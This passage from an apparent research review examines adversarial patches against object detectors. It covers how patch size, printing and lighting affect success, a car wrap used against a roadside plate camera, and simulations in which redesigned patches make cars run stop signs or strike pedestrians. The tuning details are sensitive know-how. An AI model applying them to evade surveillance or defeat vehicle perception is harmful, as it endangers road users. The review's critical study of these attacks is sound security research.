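The growing patch's success curve cannot fall, because an attack that succeeds on an image at 40 pixels also counts as a success at every larger width. Attacks that reach 160 pixels have also had more rounds of optimisation, so the curve reflects both that and the patch's size. The fixed patches give a cleaner comparison. Quadrupling their area raised the success rate by 23 points on YOLOv5, 13 on Faster R-CNN and 19 on YOLOS. Part of this increase may come from larger patches covering more of the object, because the software can place the patch on top of it. The experiments did not include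 plain patches to measure this effect.

The paper's graph and main results table give different final success rates for two detectors. For YOLOv5, the graph shows 65% to 70% but the table lists 77.5%, and the paper does not explain the gap. The difference is smaller for Faster R-CNN, with 86% to 87% in the graph and 89.7% in the table. The YOLOS figures agree.

The median number of queries on YOLOv5 is 1,079 in the main table, but 49 in the text and in a second table. For Faster R-CNN, it is 177 in one table and 8 in the other. In both cases, the larger figure is 22 times the smaller one plus 1, and the figures for fixed patches follow the same pattern. The smaller figures are therefore almost certainly rounds of optimisation, each using 22 queries. At 1,079 queries, PatchBandit needs about a hundred times fewer than the 110,000 that Lapid and colleagues allowed, not over a thousand times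 fewer, as stated in the text. It also has to start again for every image, whereas Lapid and colleagues built one patch for many. For YOLOS, both tables give 290, which does not fit the pattern. If that figure is also a count of rounds, the attack needed about 6,400 queries.

The table lists a typical drop in confidence of 0.075 for Faster R-CNN, but if 89.7% of attacks lowered confidence by at least 0.25, the average drop should be at least 0.22. Either the column measures something else or some of the attacks counted as successes did not meet the strict test.

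PatchBandit found Faster R-CNN the easiest of its three detectors to fool, with a median patch of only 0.9% of the image, while Zhu and colleagues found that it needed more patch area than YOLOv3 or SSD. The two papers used different YOLO models, different access to the detector and different tests of success. The areas they report are still compatible. If a person fills a tenth of the image, a patch covering 0.9% of the image covers 9% of the person, close to the 9.4% that LDAP needed.

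### Why the curves flatten

The success rate tends to rise steeply over some range of patch sizes and then level off. One explanation is that each object has its own minimum patch size, below which the detector still finds it. Suppose that ten pedestrians disappear once the patch is 30, 40, 50, 50, 60, 60, 60, 70, 90 and 140 pixels wide. Widening the patch from 40 to 60 pixels hides five more of them, but widening it from 100 to 140 pixels, which almost doubles its area, hides only one more because the other nine are already hidden.

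On this view, Saha and colleagues' results show the lower part of an S-shaped curve and Hoory and colleagues' results show the top. A patch in the corner of an image affects its targets only through context, so most objects would need a large patch before the attack works, and the steep part of the curve would start at a larger patch size. Nobody has tested this by enlarging the corner patch enough to see whether the curve levels off.

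Subtracting the misses caused by a plain patch can also flatten the curve of success rate against patch size. A larger plain patch causes more misses by itself, so fewer objects are left for the adversarial pattern to hide.

Success in appearing attacks can rise in steps rather than smoothly as the patch gets larger, because the detector has to report the patch itself as an object. In *TPatch*, Zhu, Ji and colleagues (2024) built patches that work only when sound waves disturb the camera's image stabiliser and blur the picture. Their success in making YOLOv5 report a patch as a stop sign jumped at widths of 32 and 64 pixels, which they linked to the three scales at which YOLOv5 looks for objects. For a board 60 cm wide and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, those widths correspond to distances of about 19 and 9 metres. The detector in an approaching car might therefore report nothing at first,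 then suddenly report a stop sign.

### Training size and printed size

Niederhut (2023), in *Area is all you need*, argued that newer clothing attacks report higher success mainly because they cover more of the body. To test this, Niederhut built two patches against YOLOv2 with the same method. One took up 30% of the person's box during training and the other 20%. Niederhut printed each patch on T-shirts at two sizes and filmed one person wearing them from 2 metres away, which gave about 200 frames per shirt. The table shows the share of frames in which the detector missed the wearer, with its average confidence in brackets:

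| Patch | Printed at 25 × 19 cm | Printed at 35 × 25 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Trained at 30% of the box | 22% (0.50) | 43% (0.33) |
| Trained at 20% of the box | 2% (0.64) | 0% (0.70) |

A shirt with a checkerboard never hid the wearer, and the average confidence was 0.83.

The second patch, which was trained for a small size, worked slightly better when printed small than large, but it was much weaker than the first patch at both sizes. Niederhut suggested that useful gradients are hard to find for very small patches. This is plausible because the software has to merge many of a pattern's pixels into one to paste it into a small area of a training photograph. The few pixels that remain have little effect on the detector's scores, so the optimiser gets little information about how to improve the pattern. An attacker who needs a small patch may therefore do better to train a larger one and shrink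 it.

The results do not support the paper's title. Doubling the printed area of the first patch roughly doubled its success rate. But the small version of the first patch succeeded 22% of the time, while the large version of the second, with about twice the area, had a success rate of 0%, so the pattern mattered more than the size. Niederhut also trained only one patch at each size, so an unlucky training run could account for part of the difference.

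Niederhut next repeated a small tile, 8 cm wide in print, over the whole shirt. The pattern hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in 89% of frames. This test also changed more than the patch's area, because the software trained the tile as a repeating pattern. Success depended on resolution as well. Shrinking the frames to half their width and height left success at 79%, but shrinking them to a quarter cut it to 7%.

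By the pinhole relation, shrinking the frames to a quarter of their width and height leaves a shirt filmed at 2 metres with as many pixels as it would have at 8 metres. The comparison with distance is imperfect because the wearer still fills the same share of the frame. Niederhut also noted that programs shrink images differently, which might affect the pattern.

Niederhut then printed three patches from screenshots of figures in other papers, and none hid the wearer in any frame. The figures may have been shrunk for publication, so the failure is weak evidence against the original results.

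### Reading the results together

| Study | Detector and access | Measure of size | Measure of success | Plain control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Suppress with a Patch* | YOLOv3, white-box | Width in a 416 px image | Share of detections lost | White patch | At most 50% below 60 px, over 90% at 100 px |
| Saha and colleagues | YOLOv2, white-box | Width in a 416 px image, beside the object | mAP, one pattern per class | White and noise patches, at 100 px | 76.5% at 50 px, 56.2% at 100 px |
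| *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches* | YOLOv5, scores only | Width in a 416 px image | Top class falls by 0.25 and to 0.10 or below | None | 48% at 80 px, 71% at 160 px |
| Zhu and colleagues (LDAP) | YOLOv3, white-box | Share of the person's box | Area needed for 95% success | None | 8.2% for one central patch, 5.6% for LDAP |
| Guesmi and colleagues | YOLOv3-tiny, white-box | Scale relative to the person's box | mAP | None | 59.0% at 0.3, 6.5% at 0.6 |
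| Hoory and colleagues | YOLOv2, white-box | Share of the car's rear | Frames with no "car" | None in the size test | Over 90% at 15% |
| Niederhut | YOLOv2, white-box | Printed size, at 2 m | Frames with no person | Checkerboard | 22% at 25 × 19 cm, 43% at 35 × 25 cm |

These rows cannot be joined into one curve, even after converting the sizes. A 100-pixel patch in a 416-pixel image covers 5.8% of the image. If it sits on a person whose box is 150 by 300 pixels, it also covers 22% of that person, well above the 8.2% that Zhu and colleagues needed for a central patch on YOLOv3. But *Suppress with a Patch* uses one pattern for all images and counts the loss of every object in the scene, while Zhu and colleagues had the much easier task of hiding one person with a pattern fitted to each photograph. Some rows also report mAP, which cannot be converted into a share of missed objects.

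A sound study of patch size would vary only the size. Researchers would train several patches at each size, because a single weak patch can look like an effect of size. These patches would start from different random patterns and get the same number of optimisation steps. Researchers would then test each patch on hundreds of new images, at positions it was not tuned for, and report the uncertainty in the results. They would also report results for a plain patch at every size, alongside those for the adversarial patches.

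They would also state the patch's share of the object's area and its width in pixels after any resizing by the detector. For a printed patch, they would add its width in centimetres and its distance from the camera. To find out which of these matters, they would have to vary each one separately, for example by showing the same patch on the same person at several image resolutions. Niederhut's test with shrunken frames does this in a limited way, with one shirt and one wearer.

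Results at a single patch size can also be misleading about defences. Zhang and colleagues found that one defence no longer made a significant difference against the strongest patch when the patch was 1.5 times its usual width.

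## How well do printed patches work in the physical world?

Printed patches fool detectors through a real camera, though usually less often than the same patterns do when added to images digitally. The drop in success rate depends on the light, the viewing angle and the size of the patch in the frame. Some comparisons exaggerate the drop caused by printing because the photographed patches filled much less of the picture than the digital ones.

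### What changes between the file and the camera

A printer cannot produce every colour in an image file, and lighting changes how the print looks on camera. In *Breaking the Illusion*, a photograph of a printed patch has paler colours and softer edges than the original file. Overexposure does more damage, because the brightest areas turn solid white and lose their pattern.

A printed patch loses visible detail as it gets further from the camera. For a pinhole camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a square 1 cm wide spans one pixel at 10 metres. Beyond that distance, a checkerboard of 1 cm squares blends into grey, and motion blur or poor focus can blend it at shorter distances. Turning a flat patch 60 degrees away from the camera halves its apparent width. On clothing, folds hide some parts of the pattern and shift others, and an arm or a bag can cover more. In Cheng and colleagues'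 digital test, covering 30% of the Thys patch undid about two thirds of its effect.

Expectation over transformation prepares a patch only for the changes its designer simulates. Eykholt et al. and Zhao et al. both simulated many views, but their stop-sign attacks still worked less well outdoors than indoors.

### Size, angle and light in one room

The researchers behind *Breaking the Illusion* printed two patches on ordinary paper and filmed them in a small indoor scene. One patch sat beside the objects and was meant to suppress all of them in YOLOv3. The other partly covered a single object to hide it from YOLOv5. The table gives YOLOv5's average confidence in each object for different sizes of the second patch:

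| Patch | Picture of a person | Potted plant | Bottle | Tennis racket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 4 × 4 cm | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| 7 × 7 cm | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| 11 × 11 cm | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| 16 × 16 cm | 0.00 | – | – | 0.00 |

The dashes mark cases in which the patch covered too much of the object for a fair test. According to the paper, in all other cases a random-noise patch left confidence at least 0.3 higher than the adversarial patch did. That cannot be true of the 4 cm row, because the picture of a person would have had to score at least 0.98 with the noise patch, and it scored only 0.70 with no patch. The researchers probably applied the rule only where the adversarial patch seemed to work.

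The sizes in centimetres also hold only for this camera position. From twice as far away, a patch would have to be 14 cm wide to span as many pixels as the 7 cm one did here.

Tilting the patch weakened it by an amount that depended on the object and the axis of rotation. The bottle mostly stayed hidden at 30 degrees, but at 60 degrees the detector's confidence in it rose to between 0.37 and 0.71 for rotation about two of the three axes. The tennis racket reappeared with only a 30-degree tilt about one axis, which raised confidence from 0.13 to 0.60 in one direction and 0.77 in the other.

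Brighter light made the patch work better against the picture of a person but worse against the tennis racket. As the room brightened from 4 to 61 lux, the detector's confidence in the person fell from 0.63 to 0.01, while its confidence in the racket rose from zero at 6 lux to about 0.7. The patch beside the objects also stopped working once bright light overexposed the image. The researchers had fixed the camera's exposure, and a camera that adjusts itself might have avoided this. Even 61 lux is dim indoor lighting, so these tests provide little evidence about daylight.

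The researchers then lit the scene with a coloured lamp and tried to reproduce the lighting by editing an image. YOLOv3's mAP was 0.40 in the real scene but 0.14 in the edited one, so the edit made the patch look far stronger than it was. The paper's headline discrepancy of "up to 64%" comes from this single pair of images, and the small network that chose the colour adjustments was trained on only 23 photographs.

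### Photographs by volunteers

*APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) tested printed patches in much more varied scenes. Twenty volunteers took 1,011 phone photographs of 60 patches in public places, choosing their own distances and angles. The patches were 10 inches (25 cm) across. All were appearing attacks, each meant to make one of three detectors report an object such as an apple, a cat or a person.

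To count, a box had to meet the APRICOT confidence (0.3) and overlap thresholds described earlier, have the intended object's label, and be no more than twice the patch's size. The size limit excluded boxes around larger things, such as a bench under the patch.

White-box success was far lower in the photographs than in edited images. But the digital patches covered 5% to 25% of the image, and the photographed ones typically about 2%. Braunegg and colleagues also give success rates by size, which makes a rough correction possible. For Faster R-CNN, digital success was 7% for patches covering less than 10% of the image, 64% for those covering 10% to 20%, and 83% for larger ones. Of the 344 photographs of patches built for that detector, 333 were in the smallest group, 9 in the middle and 2 in the largest. With that mix of sizes, the digital rate would have been

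(333 × 7% + 9 × 64% + 2 × 83%) / 344 ≈ 9%

| Detector | Edited images | Photographs | Edited images, with the photographs' mix of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 9% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 6% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 8% |

Size therefore explains the whole drop for two of the detectors and most of it for RetinaNet. Even the corrected comparison puts the photographed patches at a disadvantage, since 2% of an image is well below the smallest size tested digitally. The low success rates in the photographs are realistic for a 25 cm patch in an ordinary scene, but they are not good evidence that printing ruins a patch.

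Making the detector report any false object was easier, and white-box patches succeeded 20% to 43% of the time in the photographs. The detectors often labelled round patches as doughnuts or frisbees and square ones as kites. The volunteers did not photograph plain or random cards for comparison, so some of these errors may have been caused by the patches' bright colours and shapes rather than their adversarial patterns.

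Success with the intended object fell as the viewing angle increased. Patches built for Faster R-CNN succeeded in 21% of photographs taken almost head-on, 16% of those taken at a moderate angle, and none of the nine taken at more than 45 degrees. The optimisation had rotated the patches but never tilted them away from the camera.

### Patches rendered onto real traffic signs

Photographing thousands of printed patches is expensive. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, in *REAP*, instead drew patches digitally onto 14,651 real signs in street photographs, matching each sign's angle and lighting. Their software locates points on the sign's outline and uses them to work out its perspective. It then adjusts every pixel value P of the patch:

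P_relit = αP + β

Here β is the 20th percentile of the pixel values on the real sign, and α is the difference between the 80th and 20th percentiles. If the 80th percentile is 0.55 and the 20th is 0.15 on a sign in shade, α is 0.40. White in the patch then becomes 0.55 and black becomes 0.15, so the pattern keeps only 40% of its original contrast. The researchers chose this method by comparing several kinds of rendering with 44 photographs of printed patches on 11 real signs, each photographed in four scenes with different lighting.

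The attacker in these tests had full access to the detector and built one patch for each type of sign, using five photographs. The table gives the share of signs that each detector missed or mislabelled:

| Patches on the sign | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 18.5% | 14.1% |
| One, 10 × 10 inches | 15.4% | 33.7% | 32.0% |
| One, 10 × 20 inches | 22.4% | 42.7% | 35.4% |
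| Two, 10 × 20 inches each | 50.0% | 72.8% | 62.8% |

Hingun and colleagues concluded that existing attacks fail on most images. That is true of the two smaller patch sizes, but the largest size, a pair of patches, defeated the detectors on half to nearly three quarters of the signs. On a stop sign 36 inches wide, the smallest patch would cover about 9% of the face and the largest pair about 37%. The study compared patched signs with bare ones, so covering part of the sign may itself explain some of the increase. The largest pair is also close in size to the patterns that Eykholt and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues used, which helps explain why those earlier papers reported high success rates.

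Patches succeeded much more often in a simpler test that used drawings of signs. In a version of the benchmark with signs grouped by shape and size, the 10-inch patch succeeded on 28% to 39% of the real signs that the detectors had found without it. Pasting one standard drawing of each sign onto street backgrounds, as earlier papers had done, gave success rates of 57% to 89%. Part of this gap arises because the attacker built and tested the patch on the same drawing, while real signs differ from one another.

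Lighting reduced the patches' success more than perspective did. When Hingun and colleagues left out the relighting step, success rose by 23 points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN. Varying the patch's colours at random during optimisation did not recover the loss, which suggests that a low-contrast pattern is weaker however its designer prepares it. The researchers acknowledged that the attacker might still have done better with more than five photographs per sign.

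### Optimising for a person who walks

Researchers have recently tried to simulate the physical world more completely in some attacks. One way to handle distance is to repeat a pattern at several scales, so that some part of it is a suitable size from near or far. Zhao and colleagues' nested poster was an early example. In *MotionPatch*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) addressed movement, lighting and partial covering together.

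The scenes come from recordings by Waymo's cars and are rebuilt with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs that software can redraw from different viewpoints. Seventy of these scenes contain added pedestrians, animated with motion-capture data along hand-drawn paths. At each pixel, the software draws whichever is nearer, the pedestrian or the scene, so a parked car can hide someone's legs. It also relights the figure to match its surroundings, including nearby lamps at night. The pattern covers the torso, sleeves and trousers, although the method's name suggests a small patch.

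The loss combines the detector's confidence and a smoothness term with a penalty for brief recoveries:

L_cont = average over neighbouring frames of (higher score − lower score)

If the detector's confidence in four successive frames is 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1, the differences are 0, 0.6 and 0.6, and the penalty is their mean, 0.4. The software treats the lower score in each pair as fixed, so the optimiser can reduce the penalty only by lowering the 0.7. A steady confidence of 0.7 would carry no penalty, so the loss also needs the confidence term.

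In digital tests on Waymo scenes that the optimisation had not used, the pattern had a success rate of 85% against YOLOv5. The rate fell to 60% when the researchers optimised without movement, 62% without the reconstructed scenes, 71% without relighting and 75% without the continuity penalty.

Transfer is harder to judge because the table of white-box results and the table for patterns built on YOLOv5 list the same figures for Faster R-CNN (68.96%) and Deformable DETR (79.94%). Two separately built patterns are unlikely to match to two decimal places, so at least one table is probably mislabelled. The YOLOv5 pattern succeeded 36% of the time against RT-DETR, a newer transformer, and 19% to 40% of the time against four models that accept written descriptions.

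The researchers also filmed a pedestrian walking in the printed clothes. YOLOv5 detected the wearer in 7.5% of the video by day and 25.4% at night. With T-SEA, the next best pattern at night, it detected the wearer in 55.7% of the video. The paper's text gives no result for ordinary clothes. However, YOLOv5 detected the wearer of another adversarial pattern, AdvReal, in 94.1% of the daytime video, so neither the filming conditions nor an unusual pattern was enough to cause the misses. At 30 frames per second, a detection rate of 7.5% averages about two detections a second.

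### The Toyota and the roadside camera

In August 2026, the security professional Bill Swearingen tried to hide a whole car from a Flock camera. Flock sells roadside cameras, mainly to US police, that photograph passing vehicles and read their number plates. According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), he worked with Donut Media, a YouTube channel about cars, to wrap a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computed pattern and drive it past the camera at the Def Con conference in Las Vegas.

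Swearingen's noRecognition project had by then run about 31 million tests, in which software adjusted a pattern whenever a detector still recognised the object under it. He said its patterns defeated all 11 open-source detection algorithms he had tried. *The Camouflage Hoodie* (rawveg, 2026) adds that Swearingen had extracted detection models from real cameras, which would make the attack closer to white-box than black-box.

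According to the first reports, the camera recorded the Yaris but its software did not classify it as a car. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* cautioned that this was a single test and that Donut Media had not yet released its video. Cluley's *An "invisible" car?* (2026) reported that the wheels were a challenge and that the wrap left the number plate uncovered. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) noted that Swearingen had explained little about how the patterns work. He was raising money for clothing printed with them.

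Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), a September article about Donut Media's tests, describes a weaker effect. Without the wrap, the camera's software detected a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. Swearingen said that the camera saves a photograph only if confidence is at least 75%. With the bodywork wrapped, the camera still detected the car, and at some moments the pattern seemed to make no difference. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view through them.

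If Swearingen is right about the threshold, hiding from this camera is easier than in most published tests. A car that scores 0.70 would escape it, but a detector with APRICOT's threshold of 0.3 would still report the car. The demonstration shows that a fully covered car can get past one camera, but the article mentions no success rate over repeated passes and no plain wrap as a control. Covering the windows with plain vinyl might also have lowered the score, because windows are among the features that make a car look like a car, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the pattern.

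Covering a whole car is also different from attaching a small patch. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.7 metres wide spans 170 pixels at 10 metres, while a 40 cm patch spans 40, so the camera can pick up far more of the pattern on a wrap. A wrap is visible from every side and replaces most of the car's own surface, whereas a small patch has to outweigh everything that remains in view. A fixed roadside camera also sees passing cars from a narrower range of positions than a camera on a moving vehicle would. Even with these advantages, the pattern on the bodywork was not enough by itself, and Carscoops remarked that any human observer could pick the car out at once.

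## Does hiding an object from the detector make a car misbehave?

A patch can hide a stop sign from the detector in most video frames, and the car may still stop where it should. Driving software combines detections over time, so the outcome depends on how many frames in a row the detector misses the sign and how far the car is from the sign when that happens. Researchers study this in closed-loop tests, which feed detections into tracking, planning and braking and measure what the vehicle does. Most published closed-loop tests use simulated cars.

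### From missed frames to a missed stop

In many driving systems, the detector passes its bounding boxes to a tracker, which keeps a list of nearby objects and predicts where each will appear in the next frame. The tracker adds an object only after several detections in a row, to filter out false alarms, and removes it only after a set number of misses in a row, to bridge short gaps. A planner then uses the list to decide when to brake. Some production cars keep a detected sign in memory until they pass it, so failing to detect it again before then is harmless.

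In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on self-driving software, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) simulated a car that processed 20 frames a second. Its tracker added a stop sign after four detections in a row and dropped it after 40 misses in a row (two seconds). The car braked at 3.4 m/s², so it needed v²/(2 × 3.4) metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second.

At 30 mph (13.4 m/s), the car needs 26 metres to brake and travels another 27 metres in 40 frames. If the sign is already on the list, a patch must hide it continuously from 53 metres to 26 metres before the stop line to prevent the car from braking at all. A single detection in that stretch restarts the 40-frame count.

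| Speed | Braking distance | Distance covered in 40 frames | Where the misses must begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 3 m | 9 m | 12 m before the line |
| 20 mph | 12 m | 18 m | 30 m before the line |
| 30 mph | 26 m | 27 m | 53 m before the line |

A later run of misses can also work, because this planner speeds up again if the sign drops off the list before the car has stopped. Or the patch can keep the sign off the list entirely, by ensuring that the sign is never detected four times in a row while the car still has time to brake.

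A patch needs a very high success rate to cause forty misses in a row. If frames were independent, a patch that worked in 90% of them would have a 1.5% chance of hiding the sign in all of a given 40 frames, and one that worked in 98% would have a 45% chance. Real misses tend to cluster because successive frames show almost the same view, so the attacker's odds are probably better. Even so, Shen and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that a 98% success rate may not be enough to affect tracking.

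### High success rates, few missed stops

Shen and colleagues found that only 7.4% of studies of attacks on camera object detection had tested a whole driving system, so they tried three of the stop-sign attacks described earlier: ShapeShifter, RP2 and the attack by Zhao and colleagues. They placed the first two in a driving simulator as altered signs. They could not reproduce the third, so they dropped detections at random at the rates Zhao and colleagues had published. The car approached at 10 to 30 mph, with ten runs for each combination of settings.

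Neither RP2 nor the attack by Zhao and colleagues ever made the car cross the stop line. ShapeShifter did so at 10 mph but never at 15 mph or above, although at those speeds it hid the sign in over 99% of frames within 10 metres. The braking distances explain the difference. At 10 mph, hiding the sign over the last 12 metres is enough. At 20 mph, the attack has to start hiding the sign 30 metres away, and ShapeShifter hid it in only 69% of frames within that distance.

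Two of the three versions of the driving software failed at 10 mph. The third stopped at every speed, almost certainly because it also looked up stop signs in a stored map.

At 10 mph, RP2 and the attack by Zhao and colleagues each caused 50 consecutive misses, more than the tracker's limit, but the car still stopped. These misses probably happened while the car was too far away for the sign to be on the list.

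### Printed signs and a simulated car

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues combined printed signs with simulated driving. They tested five pairings of attack and detector: RP2 on YOLOv2, the attack by Zhao and colleagues on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, and the attack by Jia and colleagues on YOLOv3 and YOLOv5. They stood the full-size signs at the roadside and filmed them with a phone from 45 metres down to 4 metres, following the path of a car in its lane. They divided the approach into nine stretches and measured how often the detector found the sign in each, using at least 400 frames per stretch.

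They then fed these rates into a simulated car with a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software and a speed controller from the OpenPilot driver-assistance system. In each frame, the software took the sign's true position from the simulator and randomly kept or dropped the detection at the rate measured for that distance. The car made ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

The attacks hid the sign in 5% to 71% of frames, averaged over the nine stretches, but none made the car cross the stop line at any speed. The next table shows why for two of the pairings, giving the percentage of frames in which the detector missed the sign. The SysAdv columns show the same attacks after the redesign described below.

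| Distance | YOLOv2, unaltered sign | YOLOv2, RP2 | YOLOv2, RP2 with SysAdv | YOLOv5, unaltered sign | YOLOv5, Jia and colleagues | YOLOv5, Jia and colleagues with SysAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 0 | 42 | 36 | 0 | 9 | 17 |
| 5–10 m | 0 | 10 | 66 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10–15 m | 29 | 24 | 88 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 15–20 m | 69 | 65 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 47 |
| 20–25 m | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 12 | 93 |
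| 25–30 m | 100 | 100 | 100 | 11 | 52 | 100 |
| 30–35 m | 100 | 100 | 100 | 48 | 96 | 100 |
| 35–40 m | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| 40–45 m | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

This car braked hard, at about 6 m/s², and needed roughly 10 metres to stop from 25 mph, 15 from 30 mph and 20 from 35 mph. Jia and colleagues' attack hid the sign from YOLOv5 in almost all frames beyond 30 metres, but in only 12% of frames at 20 to 25 metres and almost none at 5 to 20 metres. The tracker therefore had time to register the sign before the car had to brake.

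The 71% figure comes from RP2 on YOLOv2, and most of it is not due to the patch. Averaged the same way, YOLOv2's miss rate for the unaltered sign was 66%. The detector missed that sign in every frame beyond 20 metres. Between 10 and 20 metres, it missed the altered sign slightly less often than the unaltered one. RP2 raised the miss rate only in the last 10 metres, when a car at 25 mph should already be braking.

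The finding of no violations is better supported for some detectors than for others. One results table shows the car always stopping for unaltered signs. A later table, described as including only cases in which the car always stopped for an unaltered sign, omits YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLOv3 at 35 mph. The omissions imply that the car sometimes failed to stop in those cases, which contradicts the first table. YOLOv2's short range makes failures at higher speeds likely even without an attack. Zero violations in ten runs is also compatible with a true rate of up to 31%.

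### Designing a patch around braking

Wang and colleagues then developed SysAdv, which changes how existing attacks choose the sign's apparent size during optimisation. Earlier attacks treated every pixel size within some range as equally likely, but a camera on a moving car sees some sizes more often than others.

By the pinhole relation, a sign of width L at distance D appears s = fL/D pixels wide, where f is the focal length in pixels. A car at constant speed records the same number of frames for every metre of road. The number of frames in which the sign has a given size is therefore proportional to the length of road over which it has that size:

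|dD/ds| = fL/s²

The optimiser should then draw each size s with probability proportional to 1/s². For sizes of 20, 40 and 80 pixels, the weights are in the ratio 16:4:1, so the smallest size gets 76% of the samples and the largest gets 5%, whereas uniform sampling would give each size a third.

The other change was to leave out distances that cannot affect the outcome. Once the car is closer than its braking distance, hiding the sign no longer matters, because the car could not stop in time anyway. Beyond the detector's range, the sign would go undetected even without a patch. SysAdv concentrates on the distances in between. In a separate simulation of RP2, limiting the sign's size to 30–100 pixels instead of 30–416 raised success at 10 to 15 metres from 0% to 68%, but made the patch much less effective at 4 to 5 metres.

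| Attack with SysAdv | Violations at 25 mph | At 30 mph | At 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 100% | not given | not given |
| Jia and colleagues, YOLOv3 | 40% | 100% | not given |
| Jia and colleagues, YOLOv5 | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The original attacks scored zero in all six cases, so the average rise was about 70 percentage points. Changing only the weights raised the score by 20 points, and changing only the range raised it by 28. The 10% result also required an extra smoothness term in the loss. The attacks are less effective at lower speeds because the car can start braking closer to the sign, where patches work less well.

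The original attacks failed partly because the car braked hard. Wang and colleagues repeated the YOLOv5 test at 35 mph with different settings. When the car braked at 3.4 m/s² instead of 6, the original attack caused violations in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. At that gentler rate, the car has to start braking 36 metres from the line, where the original attack hid the sign in every frame. YOLOv5 also missed an unaltered sign in 75% of frames at 35 to 40 metres, so the car might sometimes have failed without any attack. SysAdv caused violations in 90% to 100% of runs at every setting.

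Pedestrians were easier to hide than signs. In simulated runs, the car hit a pedestrian wearing an adversarial T-shirt from 2020 in 47% of cases on average. The collision rate ranged from zero at 25 mph on YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 to 100% at 30 and 35 mph on YOLOv2. The claim that earlier attacks had no effect on driving therefore applies to the stop-sign attacks, not to patches in general. Redesigning the shirt with SysAdv raised the average collision rate to 82%. The paper gives no collision rate for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, so some of these collisions may reflect the detectors' limited range.

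### What injected detections leave out

Dropping detections at random preserves the average miss rate at each distance but not the order of the misses. If real misses come in clusters, the simulation will underestimate how often a patch causes enough consecutive misses for the tracker to drop the object. The simulation also treats each detection as either present or absent and uses the sign's true position, so it cannot show the effect of a misplaced box.

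The other method, placing the altered sign in a virtual scene, depends on how realistic the images are. Shen and colleagues compared ShapeShifter's effect in their simulator with 20 real approaches at 10 mph and found an average correlation of 0.75 between the detector's confidence scores in the two settings. Confidence tends to rise as any sign gets closer, which would produce some correlation by itself, so this result is weaker support for the simulator's realism than it seems.

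Wang and colleagues also used white-box attacks and acknowledged that the effect on real self-driving systems remains unclear. They suggested checking camera detections against lidar, which measures distance with lasers and could detect a pedestrian the camera misses.

### Stop signs in newer simulations

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, tested a SysAdv patch on a simulated car with a simpler stopping rule. The car began to stop once the detector had found the sign in three frames within a short window, at least two of them in a row. Without a patch, it stopped safely at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h. With the patch, the undefended car's performance worsened rapidly as its speed rose. At 40 km/h, it missed over half of its stops even when the researchers weakened the patch by matching its brightness more closely to its surroundings.

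In their outdoor test, however, a printed patch had no effect between 20 and 12 metres from the camera. It hid the sign in 78% of frames at 12 to 8 metres and in all frames at 8 to 4 metres. At 40 km/h and 20 frames a second, a car would record about 14 frames between 20 and 12 metres, far more than the three it needed. The printed patch would therefore probably not have prevented the stop, although a different camera or a larger print might change that.

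Two other simulations provide less evidence about adversarial patterns. In *RACF* (2026), the patch covered 90% to 100% of the stop sign because success in earlier trials had depended largely on coverage. Covering the sign with plain card might have worked as well. *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that several published attacks made a simulated car brake late and pass the sign. Its detector scored only 75% on the unaltered sign, which left little margin for any drop in performance.

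### Making a car stop is easier than making it swerve

Trackers add objects faster than they remove them. With Shen and colleagues' settings, an appearing attack needs only four successful frames in a row to add a false sign to the tracker's list, while a hiding attack needs 40 to remove a real one. Appearing attacks can still fail. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a new appearing attack made the vehicle stop in every trial, but earlier attacks never did.

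Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) compared stopping and steering attacks on three driving programs from a public competition in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*. In these end-to-end systems, a neural network turns camera images directly into a planned path or driving commands, so the patches targeted the driving decision rather than a detector's boxes. All three programs stopped for the stopping patch. One of them, TCP, drove past a patch of random noise, so its response depended on the patch's pattern. The researchers had switched off the simulator's lighting effects on the patches, which made the attack easier.

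The steering attack on TCP failed at first. The patch made the network plan a left turn into the opposing lane, but the car kept going straight because a separate rule compared the plan with the GPS route and overrode the plan. When the researchers disabled the rule, the car left its lane. On another program, NEAT, the patch failed even without the rule, probably because the controller that turns planned paths into steering commands smoothed out the change.

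Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, tried to make pedestrians look like a stop sign to SimLingo, a driving program that uses a language model. They hid an adversarial pattern in a picture of a red camellia and put the picture on simulated T-shirts. One pedestrian wearing the whole picture never stopped the car, and neither did two pedestrians standing still, each wearing half. When the pair walked alongside the car, which kept the picture in view for longer, the car stopped in five of ten runs.

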